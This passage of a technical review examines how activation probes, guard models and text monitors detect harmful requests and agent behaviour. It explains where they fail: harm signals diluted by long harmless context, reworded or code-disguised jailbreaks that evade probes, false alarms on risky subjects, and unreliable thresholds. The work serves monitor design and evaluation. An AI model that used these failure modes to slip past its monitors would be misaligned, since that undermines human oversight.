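The strength of the surviving signal is uncertain. In the middle layers, the average size of the heads' contributions under attack was 72% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama 3 and 56% in Llama 2. These averages ignore whether a contribution is positive or negative, and the paper gives no matching figure for harmless requests, so some of what remains may be unrelated to harm. Suppressing the strengthened heads lowered the averages by only another 14% and 18%, so other components must also contribute.

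Yin and colleagues call this a harm signal, although they measured it along the refusal direction. For Llama 3, they took that direction from layer 12, the depth where Chua and colleagues found harm and refusal most alike in Llama 3.1. A reading at that layer probably mixes the two, which may explain why it persists under jailbreaks that lower the refusal reading in later layers.

To test whether the signal is useful, the team built a detector from it. The detector selects the components that best separate harmful examples from harmless ones, standardises their readings for a new prompt and combines the highest readings into a score. It needs labelled examples to select the components but no further training. The table gives the detector's F1, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. For the harmful class, F1 combines the share of harmful inputs caught with the share of alarms that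 are correct. WildGuard is a separate language model trained to classify prompts.

| Monitor | Ten datasets, weighted average | WildJailbreak | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B's own refusals | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.887 |
| Detector on Llama 3 8B | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.964 |
| Detector on Llama 2 7B | 0.752 | 0.880 | 0.649 |
| WildGuard | 0.880 | 0.978 | 0.970 |

The gap between the first two rows is direct evidence that activations contain usable information about harm that the model's behaviour doesn't reveal. However, the detector draws on many components, not just the heads that withstand jailbreaks, so its success doesn't show that those heads are responsible. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmful, so F1 is a poor guide to how the detector would perform at the false-alarm rates that deployment requires.

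### Where a monitor should read

These results favour middle and late layers over early ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) computed a separate harm direction for each layer and measured the final token's reading in four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, readings for harmful prompts were near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily through the middle layers, while readings for harmless prompts stayed near zero throughout. The final token has to collect information from the rest of the prompt, and it can collect more at each layer.

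Their monitor uses the shape of this rise instead of the reading from a single layer. It summarises the readings in seven numbers, such as the layer where they first become high and how consistently they increase. With OLMo2-7B, it scored an F1 of 98.4 out of 100 on WildJailbreak, against 96.9 for the best of four text monitors, which the paper does not name. It trailed the best of the four by 4 points on the ToxicChat dataset and by 8 on the OpenAI Moderation dataset.

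Reading several layers doesn't recover the harm signal for every prompt. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1, the reworded requests had negative harm readings at nearly all layers, and the code-disguised ones stayed near zero at every layer. To detect these prompts, a monitor has to use a better direction or read a different token.

A monitor that reads every token doesn't rely on attention to carry the harm signal to the last one. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) maps probe scores across a prompt about employment scams and finds the highest scores on manipulative phrases and scam-related words. The developer of such a monitor needs a suitable rule for combining the scores from each token.

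Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added a question about harm before the final token. When a probe reads only that token, the question may help by making the harmful words more relevant to the heads that read them. In the earlier example, this would raise the words' scores above 5. The question still can't remove the limit that Veličković and colleagues proved.

### Monitors that read text

Text monitors normally use softmax attention too, so dilution should affect them. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They removed any Wikipedia passage that a guard model flagged as unsafe, placed short labelled samples inside the remaining text, and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words.

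On average, the guard models caught about 76% of unsafe samples at the shortest length but only 25% at the longest. The share of safe samples they labelled correctly fell by only about one percentage point. Most guard models therefore failed by missing harm, although a few also produced more incorrectly formatted output, which the team counted as errors.

To separate dilution from length, Chen and colleagues filled other inputs with copies of the same unsafe sample. These inputs were just as long but contained no harmless text, and the share caught fell only from 85% to 68%. Length alone therefore lowered the share by about 18 percentage points, while length and dilution together lowered it by 51. The control isn't perfect, since a passage repeated hundreds of times is an odd input and gives the monitor many chances to detect it. With other kinds of filler, the combined decline was smaller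 but still large: 41 points for chatbot conversations, 35 for code and 33 for Chinese text.

The team then looked inside six of the guard models, at the token from which each produces its verdict. Between the shortest and longest inputs, this token's attention to the unsafe sample fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while the input became 128 times longer. The models therefore resisted dilution fairly well, but not well enough to keep their preference for answering "unsafe" from falling too. That preference remained correlated with attention to the unsafe sample after the team adjusted for length. The top 5% of attention heads supplied between 28% and 52% of the attention to the unsafe sample.

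Two interventions support a causal link. Letting the guard models read only the unsafe sample raised the share caught from 48% to 70%, while letting them read only the same amount of random filler lowered it to 24%. Multiplying attention to the sample by eight in the most selective heads raised the share caught by 6 points, but doing so in random heads didn't help. The small gain suggests that the selective heads account for only part of the failure.

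### Repairing long-context failures

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies that require no retraining. The first splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each separately and flags the whole input if any piece is unsafe. The second sharpens attention in the selected heads by dividing their relevance scores by a number τ below 1. In the example with ten harmful tokens among 100,000, setting τ to 0.5 would widen the gap in scores from 5 to 10 and raise the harm signal from 0.015 to 0.69.

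The team chose the settings for both methods separately for each guard model and range of input lengths. Across five test sets, splitting improved the average score by 22 points and sharpening by 13. The score was F1 for test sets that included safe inputs and the share of attacks caught for the others. Splitting improved the weakest models' scores by up to 40 points but did not help the most robust model. It also takes more computation and gives a long harmless input many chances to cause a false alarm, just as the maximum rule does for probes. A harmful request could also escape detection if its parts look harmless separately and fall in different pieces.

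The problem extends beyond specialised guard models. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) describes a test in which language models had to extract the harmful sentences from a text. When harmless sentences were added and the number of harmful ones stayed the same, the models missed more harmful sentences and wrongly extracted more harmless ones.

Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, tested much longer inputs with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, three of the most capable models at the time. The models had to find dangerous actions in records of AI agents writing software. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the original record, the models missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often. Detection was worst when the action was in the middle of the record. Longer reasoning usually helped, as did checking the record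 at several points along the way. Reminders of the task helped the models find obvious dangerous actions but not subtle ones.

Long inputs can also make a text monitor too suspicious. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) asked seven Claude models to rate simulated bank-transfer records from 1 to 5 for suspicion. Beyond 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave malicious and harmless records nearly the same average rating, and in some long records the harmless version scored higher. The team then had one model list the relevant facts and another judge only that list. For most of the violations tested, this restored a difference of more than 1.5 points between malicious and harmless records. Like splitting, this method works by removing harmless text before the final judgement.

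### What a monitor gains from the model's own computation

Activation monitors might still have an advantage if the original activations contain information that no later reading of the text can recover. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested this on four open models. In the main task, a model judged whether someone had behaved wrongly, after a user hinted at the answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

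The monitor was a small add-on that read the model's stored computations and output yes or no. The team trained one version on the original run and others on runs in which the same model processed a paraphrase of the conversation, the same words in a different format, or the same words preceded by an added instruction. Every version had to predict what happened in the original run.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC across the four models |
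|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same words, different format | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same words, added instruction | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |

The original run improved the AUROC by 0.004 to 0.014 over the best alternative for each model. The gain was often larger on examples where paraphrasing the question changed how the model behaved without the hint. In those cases, the outcome depends on details of the particular run, which a rerun may not reproduce.

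Most of the information these monitors used was therefore available to anyone who ran the same model on the same text. If that also holds for harmful content, an activation monitor has little additional information to use when surrounding text weakens the signal. But the task was to predict how a hint affected a one-word answer, and the training inputs had at most about 6,000 tokens. Oldfield and colleagues leave very long inputs to future work.

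The weakness therefore seems to affect language models generally, but activation monitors can avoid part of it if they don't dilute the signal themselves. A text monitor normally has to combine all the evidence at the token where it gives its verdict, while a probe can read the activations at the harmful words. In the Gemini tests on very long inputs, the probe that took the highest rolling average missed fewer attacks than either text monitor, but the probe that used attention weighting over the whole input missed more than both.

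## False alarms on harmless text about risky subjects

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its harmful training examples from its harmless ones, which may be only that the harmful ones discuss a dangerous subject. If so, a harmless text that combines several risky subjects will get a high score, even if the model represents each concept separately. From the score alone, this looks like interference between many active concepts.

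### A probe that learned "risky subject"

Suppose a model represents intent to harm and five risky concepts along perpendicular directions, so none of them interferes with another. The five concepts are dangerous substances, injury, breaking in, evading detection and step-by-step instructions. Every harmful training example expresses intent to harm and activates two of the five concepts, and each concept appears equally often across these examples. The ordinary training examples activate neither intent to harm nor any of the five concepts.

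A probe built from the difference between the two averages has a weight of 1 for intent and 0.4 for each risky concept. Harmful examples score 1.8 and ordinary ones 0, so the developer puts the threshold at 0.9. The probe then makes no errors on its training data, but it flags all three of these harmless texts:

| Harmless text | Risky concepts it activates | Intent to harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
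| A hospital's poison-control manual | Dangerous substances, injury, instructions | Absent | 1.2 |
| A security course | Breaking in, evading detection, instructions | Absent | 1.2 |
| A crime novel | Dangerous substances, injury, breaking in, evading detection | Absent | 1.6 |

A harmless text with only one or two risky concepts would score 0.4 or 0.8 and pass. The false alarms start when risky concepts accumulate, although there is no overlap between directions. A probe that read only intent would give all three texts a score of 0. (The novel is the hardest case in practice, because its characters intend harm even though its author doesn't.)

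An experimenter could tell the two causes apart by adding different kinds of concepts to a harmless text. In this example, adding 200 unrelated concepts, such as gardening or the French language, leaves the score unchanged, while adding three risky ones raises it by 1.2. With random interference, the 200 unrelated concepts would have the larger effect. In the earlier illustration with 4,096 dimensions, 200 unrelated concepts typically shift a reading by 0.22, while three concepts shift it by 0.03.

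A few related concepts could also raise the probe's reading through the systematic interference described earlier. A second check is to compare the probe with a classifier that only counts words, which has no activations and therefore no superposition. If both make the same false alarms, overlapping directions aren't needed to explain them.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) makes this second check with 450 pairs of requests. Each pair contains a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same subject, phrased similarly. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

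The probes were not trained on these pairs. For each of five open models, Schwarz computed a direction from 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 everyday instructions, then set the threshold to catch about 95% of a separate group of AdvBench requests. The table compares the main set of 70 matched pairs with a broad test whose harmless requests come from XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous.

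| Range across five models | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–98% | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1.2% | 69–99% |

With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. Almost none of the XSTest prompts set off an alarm, so a low false-alarm rate on prompts that merely sound dangerous is weak evidence of how a monitor will treat legitimate work on a dangerous subject. The Gemini probes described earlier had a milder version of the problem, flagging hard negatives at least five times as often as other short harmless inputs.

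The probes' scores partly reflected the requested action, since the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores varied so much between pairs that no single threshold worked well. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate was still 23% to 33%.

A classifier trained on word counts failed in much the same way. Its AUROC was 0.976 on the broad test but 0.535 on the matched pairs, where it flagged 66% of the harmless requests. A version that counted short sequences of letters flagged 80%. Neither classifier uses activations, so the choice of training data is enough to produce this kind of failure.

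Changing the type of probe didn't solve the problem. Schwarz trained logistic regression and two kinds of non-linear classifier on the same activations. These classifiers flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests in the matched pairs, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Training on matched pairs worked much better, raising the AUROC on held-out pairs to between 0.980 and 0.995 on the three models that Schwarz tested this way. The activations therefore contained the information needed to tell the requests apart, and interference had not made it unreadable. But a word counter trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so the improved probes may have learned to detect more useful words rather than the concept of intent.

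Broader training data may also help. Schwarz fitted two other methods to a collection of requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, none from the 70 matched pairs. With thresholds set on that collection, the methods flagged 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the pairs and 13% to 26% of the harmless ones. Schwarz changed both the data and the method, so it is unclear which was responsible.

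*False Sense of Security* (2025) identifies two shortcuts that probes for malicious prompts tend to learn, the phrasing of instructions and particular trigger words. One probe was at least 99% accurate on each of four sets of malicious prompts, but between 18% and 37% accurate on "cleaned" versions that control for such patterns.

### Roads without cars

A study of image recognition shows more directly how a probe can learn what usually accompanies a concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, on the activations of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Each probe learned from 50 images with the object and 50 without it.

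They then tested how much of a probe's accuracy depended on the object itself:

1. Train a probe to detect, say, horses.
2. Collect 50 images without horses that this probe wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these false alarms from other images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images with and without horses.

The second kind of probe was trained on images that didn't show the object it was supposed to detect, but still classified 74% of the test images correctly on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. By comparison, probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

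The ordinary car probe and the probe trained on false alarms share a component that seems to come from cars' surroundings. Images generated to strongly activate the ordinary car probe contained stretches of road and vegetation, which became much less prominent when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the shared component.

The team also replaced the backgrounds of test images with random ones. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy fell less for probes trained to match the object's outline, from 63% to 59%. Pasting an object onto a random background makes an odd picture, which may account for some of the loss.

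Fifty examples of each kind are very few for activations with so many dimensions, and language-model monitors are often trained on far more. But more examples don't remove a shortcut that holds in all of them. The training data for a car probe therefore needs to include empty roads, just as the data for a harm probe needs to include poison-control manuals.

### What compliance detectors read

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tests monitors that check whether a written scenario breaks a written rule. For example, the rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the scenario might describe a company that kept it for 400. The tests cover 20 areas, including data protection, medical privacy, financial regulation and the content policies of online platforms.

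The main probe, the last-token one from the earlier comparison of aggregation rules, is a difference between two averages computed for each area from a small set of labelled examples. The team deleted or changed the rule in the text and retrained the probe each time:

| Text given to the probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
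| Scenario with another rule from the same area | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from a different area | 0.955 |
| Rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

The rule made no difference. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether a scenario sounds like a violation, which was enough to get most labels right in this collection. The result held on four larger models, with small and rare exceptions.

The probe's AUROC of 0.952 is also less impressive than it looks. The team chose the best layer for each area, and random directions given the same choice averaged 0.714, well above the 0.5 expected by chance. A word counter reached 0.896, and a direction trained to separate positive from negative film reviews reached 0.914. The probe clearly beat the best simple baseline in 11 of the 20 areas, one short of the minimum the team had set before the experiments. After the team removed the effects of vocabulary,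 sentiment and length, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.771, against 0.587 for random directions, so it detected something beyond those features.

To rule out shortcuts, the team wrote 200 groups of four cases, pairing each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one group, the first rule lets a bank run simplified checks on dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. The second rule swaps the limits. One scenario involves a personal account and the other an institutional account, both holding $2,500. Simplified checks would break only the first rule for the personal account and only the second for the institutional account, so the answer can't be determined from the rule or the scenario alone.

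No score that simply adds a number for the rule to a number for the scenario can get all four cases right. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the numbers for the two rules, *s*₁ and *s*₂ those for the scenarios, and *t* the threshold. Both violations must score above the threshold:

*r*₁ + *s*₁ > *t* and *r*₂ + *s*₂ > *t*

The two prohibited cases each score above *t*, so their scores total more than 2*t*. The two permitted cases score *r*₁ + *s*₂ and *r*₂ + *s*₁, which have the same total, so at least one of them must also score above *t*. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the rule with the scenario in the activation that the probe reads.

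Guessing would get all four cases right in 6.25% of the groups.

| Detector | AUROC | Groups with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counter | 0.500 | 0% |
| Original probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on these cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Language model, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same language model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

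Only step-by-step reasoning did well, although the team tested it on just 40 of the groups. Latent Policy Guard is a text monitor designed to apply whatever policy it receives. In a further test, it correctly cited the position of the relevant rule in 91% to 95% of cases. But when the team replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases.

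Two other safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, also performed at chance. They don't take a custom rule as input, so they could not have passed.

Harmful intent poses a similar problem, because a poisoner and a hospital can use the same chemistry. But people often state their purpose in words that a probe can detect, whereas these cases require comparing numbers with limits.

The 20 areas also shared much of the same signal. In the smallest model, the 20 probe directions had about as much variety as one or two independent directions would, and in two larger models, about as much as three or four. A probe trained for one area had an average AUROC of 0.943 on the others. Thresholds transferred less reliably. A threshold set to flag 5% of harmless cases in one area typically flagged about 7% in another, but more than 25% in the worst 5% of combinations.

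The team also tested the probe on harmless prompts that had nothing to do with compliance:

| Detector | XSTest | OR-Bench | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 43.7% | 32.7% | 18.2% |
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 75.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 5.6% | 56.8% | 0.1% |
| Word counter | 40.6% | 40.6% | 42.5% |

The figures are the shares of harmless prompts that each monitor flagged. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts designed to resemble harmful ones. The two text monitors rarely flagged XSTest but flagged most of OR-Bench, so false alarms on risky-sounding text are not limited to monitors that read activations.

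### Separate detectors joined by rules

If one broad "risk" score causes the false alarms, a developer could detect narrower concepts separately and raise an alarm only for particular combinations. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. A small recurrent network reads the outputs of the model's attention layers at each token and estimates the probability that each of 23 concepts is present. The concepts include "threaten", "build trust", "payment tools" and "taxation".

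Rules then combine the concepts with "and" and "or", as in these examples:

| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Create content AND (tell the user to click OR tell the user to provide something OR personal information) |
| Tax scam | Threaten AND taxation |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics |
| Online shopping scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any of seven instructions to the user, such as "buy" or "send" |

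The team trained the detectors by asking the model to revise short texts while thinking about one concept at a time. A developer can change a rule without retraining anything, and each alarm lists the concepts that caused it.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse with conversations written by GPT-4.1. For each kind they included 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects, such as questions about an ethnic group's history in the test for racist content. They compared GAVEL with a single classifier that reads the same kind of activations but learned directly from examples of each misuse. These are the false-alarm rates with Mistral 7B:

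| Harmless conversations | Single classifier | GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Related to phishing | 35% | 0% |
| Related to election propaganda | 12% | 2% |
| Related to tax scams | 1% | 2% |
| Average for all nine kinds | 7% | Under 1% |
| Ordinary chatbot conversations (UltraChat) | 3% | 8.8% |
| Everyday dialogues (DialogSum) | 0% | 0.8% |

GAVEL raised far fewer false alarms than the classifier on the related conversations. It didn't do so by missing more misuse, since its average balanced accuracy was 96%, against 92% for the classifier. On ordinary chatbot conversations, GAVEL raised more false alarms than the classifier, possibly because it checks each conversation against nine rules. If each rule fired by mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 9% of conversations would set off at least one.

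The rules themselves may also cause false alarms. A student's essay about an election involves both creating content and electoral politics, so it satisfies the propaganda rule even if both detectors are right. A real shop that asks for a delivery address and card details satisfies the shopping-scam rule, because none of the four rules above includes the intent to deceive that separates a scam from a real shop. GAVEL flagged none of the harmless shopping conversations in the main test, but elsewhere in the paper it flagged 4% in one comparison and 14% in another.

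### When a crowded text satisfies a rule by accident

Requiring several concepts makes a rule strict only if most texts contain few of them. Suppose a conversation activates some of GAVEL's 23 concepts at random. The chance that it happens to include every concept a rule requires is:

| Concepts found in the conversation | Rule with two concepts | Rule with three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 0.06% |
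| 6 | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 26% | 12% |

When a text activates twelve concepts instead of three, an accidental match becomes 22 times as likely for a rule that requires two concepts and 220 times as likely for a rule that requires three. The stricter rule loses most of its advantage on texts that activate many concepts. Real concepts don't occur at random, which probably makes false alarms even more common on risky subjects, because taxation, payment tools and personal information tend to appear together in harmless text too. "Or" clauses also give a rule more ways to match.

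False alarms here depend on how many concepts appear anywhere in the text that the rule covers. Rozenfeld and colleagues usually apply the rule to the whole conversation, so a concept counts if it is detected even once. If a model were writing a long crime novel, a gangster's threat in chapter two and an accountant's remarks in chapter nine would together satisfy the tax-scam rule. This could happen without any single activation containing many concepts or any concept directions overlapping.

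Interference could still cause individual detectors to make mistakes. In 54% of the test dialogues, several concepts passed their thresholds at the same token. Rozenfeld and colleagues take this as evidence that the detectors can separate concepts that occur together, even though they learned each one separately. But the analysis does not compare these detections with labels for each token, so some could be false.

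A shorter window would stop the novel from matching, but it could miss a romance scam, in which the model may build trust for many turns before it asks for money. With the long window, harmless text also can't cancel an earlier detection. When the team surrounded harmful content with unrelated text, GAVEL still caught at least 86% of every kind of misuse, while GPT-4, reading the text, caught at most 55% of any kind. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave the design of better windows to future work.

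## Alarms over whole agent transcripts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reading what they return. Its transcript is hard to monitor because it mixes the user's requests with the model's reasoning, code, error messages and text that strangers wrote on websites or in emails, and any harm may be confined to a few steps. Transcripts can also be very long. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 agent transcripts for tracing why tasks fail, the median transcript has 145 steps. The step that caused the failure typically comes 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of transcripts more than 100 steps follow it. These are ordinary failures, but a harmful step could be followed by just as many others.

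### Counting false alarms per task

One alarm can interrupt a whole task, so users care about the share of harmless tasks with at least one alarm. That share depends on how the flagged steps are spread across tasks, as well as on how many steps are flagged. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of the steps in 100 harmless tasks of 50 steps each. The 50 flagged steps interrupt half of the tasks if each is in a different task, but only 1% of the tasks if they are all in the same one.

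If false alarms were independent across steps, a monitor that flags 5% of harmless steps would interrupt 64% of harmless 20-step tasks and nearly all harmless 145-step tasks, by the compounding formula given earlier. To interrupt only 5% of the harmless 145-step tasks, it could flag at most about one harmless step in 2,800.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from several mainstream monitors of agent transcripts were false. These monitors don't necessarily read activations. The share of alarms that are false depends on how many of the tested transcripts are unsafe, so it can't be converted into a per-task false-alarm rate without that number. False and true alarms also often had similar scores, so a higher threshold would remove many true alarms along with the false ones.

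### A high AUROC with no detections

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, examined whether monitors that rank inputs well also give useful alarms once the threshold is fixed. The audit covers four settings:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Whether an input is high-stakes, as in the work of McKenzie and colleagues | One input |
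| Refusals | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, before it answers | One request |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey an attacker's instruction in a tool result | One attacked task, with ten attempts |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | One task template |

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses activations, one that uses only the visible text, and a joint monitor that combines the two. The text-based monitors use word counts and, in every setting except the first, predictions from a larger language model. Gao chose thresholds on separate harmless cases, aiming for false-alarm rates of at most 5% and 10%, and did not change them after seeing the test results.

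| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Caught, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, text | 0.940 | 37.7% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| High-stakes, joint | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| Refusals, joint | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
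| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

Adding activations clearly helped in the first two settings, where the joint monitor's detection rate at the 5% setting was 26 and 11 percentage points higher than the text-based monitor's. But neither joint monitor reached Gao's minimum detection rate of 80%.

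In the AgentDojo test, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, did tasks in simulated workplaces. The monitors read its activations just after it received a tool result containing the attacker's instruction. Each case was ten attempts at the same task. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt scored above the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 cases, 75 included a safe attempt and 38 an unsafe one, so 31 counted towards both rates.

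The monitor that averages activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. This could happen if, for example, every unsafe attempt scored above 92% of the safe attempts and below the other 8%. The AUROC would then be 0.92, but any threshold that flags fewer than 8% of safe attempts would miss every unsafe one. Counting by case makes the problem worse, because the AUROC compares single attempts, while one high score among several attempts is enough to cause a false alarm. If attempts were independent, 57% of cases with ten safe attempts would include at least one in that top 8%.

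The other three AgentDojo monitors failed in a different way, by raising too many false alarms. Their thresholds were set for a 10% false-alarm rate, but the rates on the test cases were 18.7% to 20.0%. The last-token monitor raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases. Gao calculates that 14 or more would occur only 0.17% of the time if the test cases came from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold. The two sets of cases used different tasks but the same agent, simulated workplaces and type of attack, so a threshold may not be reliable even for similar tasks.

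The results depend heavily on the use of ten attempts per task, which represents a system that retries its tasks. With only the first attempt at each task, the text-based monitor caught 35.7% of unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 5.3% for ten attempts. The joint monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% setting was between 10.6% and 11.8% for one, three or five attempts, but 20.0% for ten. There were too few cases to give a reliable estimate for an agent that tries each task once. Even the full test had 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance.

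A monitor can become more useful even as its AUROC falls. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor with a focus on low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. At the 5% setting, the same approach reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

On AgentDojo, activations added nothing to what the text-based monitor could already detect. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) reports a similar result for 96 groups of AgentDojo tasks. Across three models and four conditions, probes trained on attack-free runs to recognise incorrect behaviour did not consistently outperform simple measures of the model's uncertainty, such as the probability it assigned to the words of its own tool call.

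### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A developer who wants a false-alarm rate below 5% has to choose the threshold from a limited sample of harmless cases. The most cautious choice is the highest score in the sample. The true false-alarm rate will then exceed 5% only if the sample happens to contain none of the highest-scoring 5% of all harmless cases. For *m* independent cases, the probability of this is

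0.95ᵐ

which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. At least 59 independent harmless cases are therefore necessary to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a rate of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues used for several of their classifiers.

A larger sample of harmless cases allows a lower threshold, which catches more harmful ones. With the 100 harmless cases available for AgentDojo, Gao could set the threshold at the second-highest score for the 5% setting and the fifth-highest for the 10% setting.

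ST-WebAgentBench provided only 23 independent harmless cases. If the threshold were set at their highest score, the true false-alarm rate would have a 31% chance of exceeding 5% and a 9% chance of exceeding 10%. Gao's procedure therefore abstains, setting no threshold. The monitor then never raises an alarm, so its false-alarm and detection rates are both zero. Although the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, the developer had no justified way to turn its scores into alarms.

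Scoring more steps of the same tasks wouldn't solve this, because steps within one run share most of their text and repeated runs share the task. The ST-WebAgentBench test data contained 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs, but only 28 independent harmless templates.

The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble the sample. AgentDojo had more than enough harmless cases for the 10% setting, but its false-alarm rate was still almost twice as high as intended. Even with a certified threshold, a monitor may catch little harm, as the mean-activation monitor shows.

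### A probe trained on parts of transcripts

Sample size was much less of a problem for Alfano and colleagues, who used 3,846 harmless transcripts to set thresholds for their recurrent monitor, the Iris Cyber Probe. They work at Reflection AI, which developed Beam, the model whose activations the probe reads, and the company ran all the tests of its own monitor. Other researchers can train and test probes on Beam because Reflection released the model's weights in October 2026, as Marshall reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026).

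The training data contained 52,387 conversations, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. Just over half came from deployment and the rest from outside vendors and automated red teaming, in which one language model plays a user and tries to get an agent to help with a given goal. Another language model divided each conversation into chunks, each covering a distinct request, action or explanation. It then labelled the chunks by answering a fixed set of questions about the company's cybersecurity policy. It left a chunk unlabelled if its answers were inconclusive, and labelled 1,041,072 chunks in total.

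At each token, the probe compresses Beam's activation from 5,120 numbers to 64, uses those 64 to update a running memory of 128 numbers, and computes a score from that memory. During training, the highest-scoring tokens in a chunk count most, so the probe learns to avoid isolated high scores in harmless chunks, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

The test set contained 6,282 other transcripts. The team set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts:

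| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmful transcripts caught | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 (text) | 72.7% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (text) | 60.6% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (text) | 52.0% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The probe's lead over Kimi K3 is 20 percentage points for chunks but less than 2 for whole transcripts. If the first alarm ends the session, the smaller gap is the one that matters. The larger gap matters if the developer wants to intervene only while the agent is doing something harmful. With a stricter target of 1%, the probe also led clearly on whole transcripts, catching 80.2% compared with 73.3% for the best text monitor.

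The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on a million labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, while the text monitors were general-purpose models that received a written policy and judged each chunk once. The probe had no clear advantage on single requests outside an agent task. It caught 78.7% of 1,000 harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of 750 harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.

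### Memory, labels and data

Alfano and colleagues also compared several probe designs. The scores below are a version of the AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%, scaled so that random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

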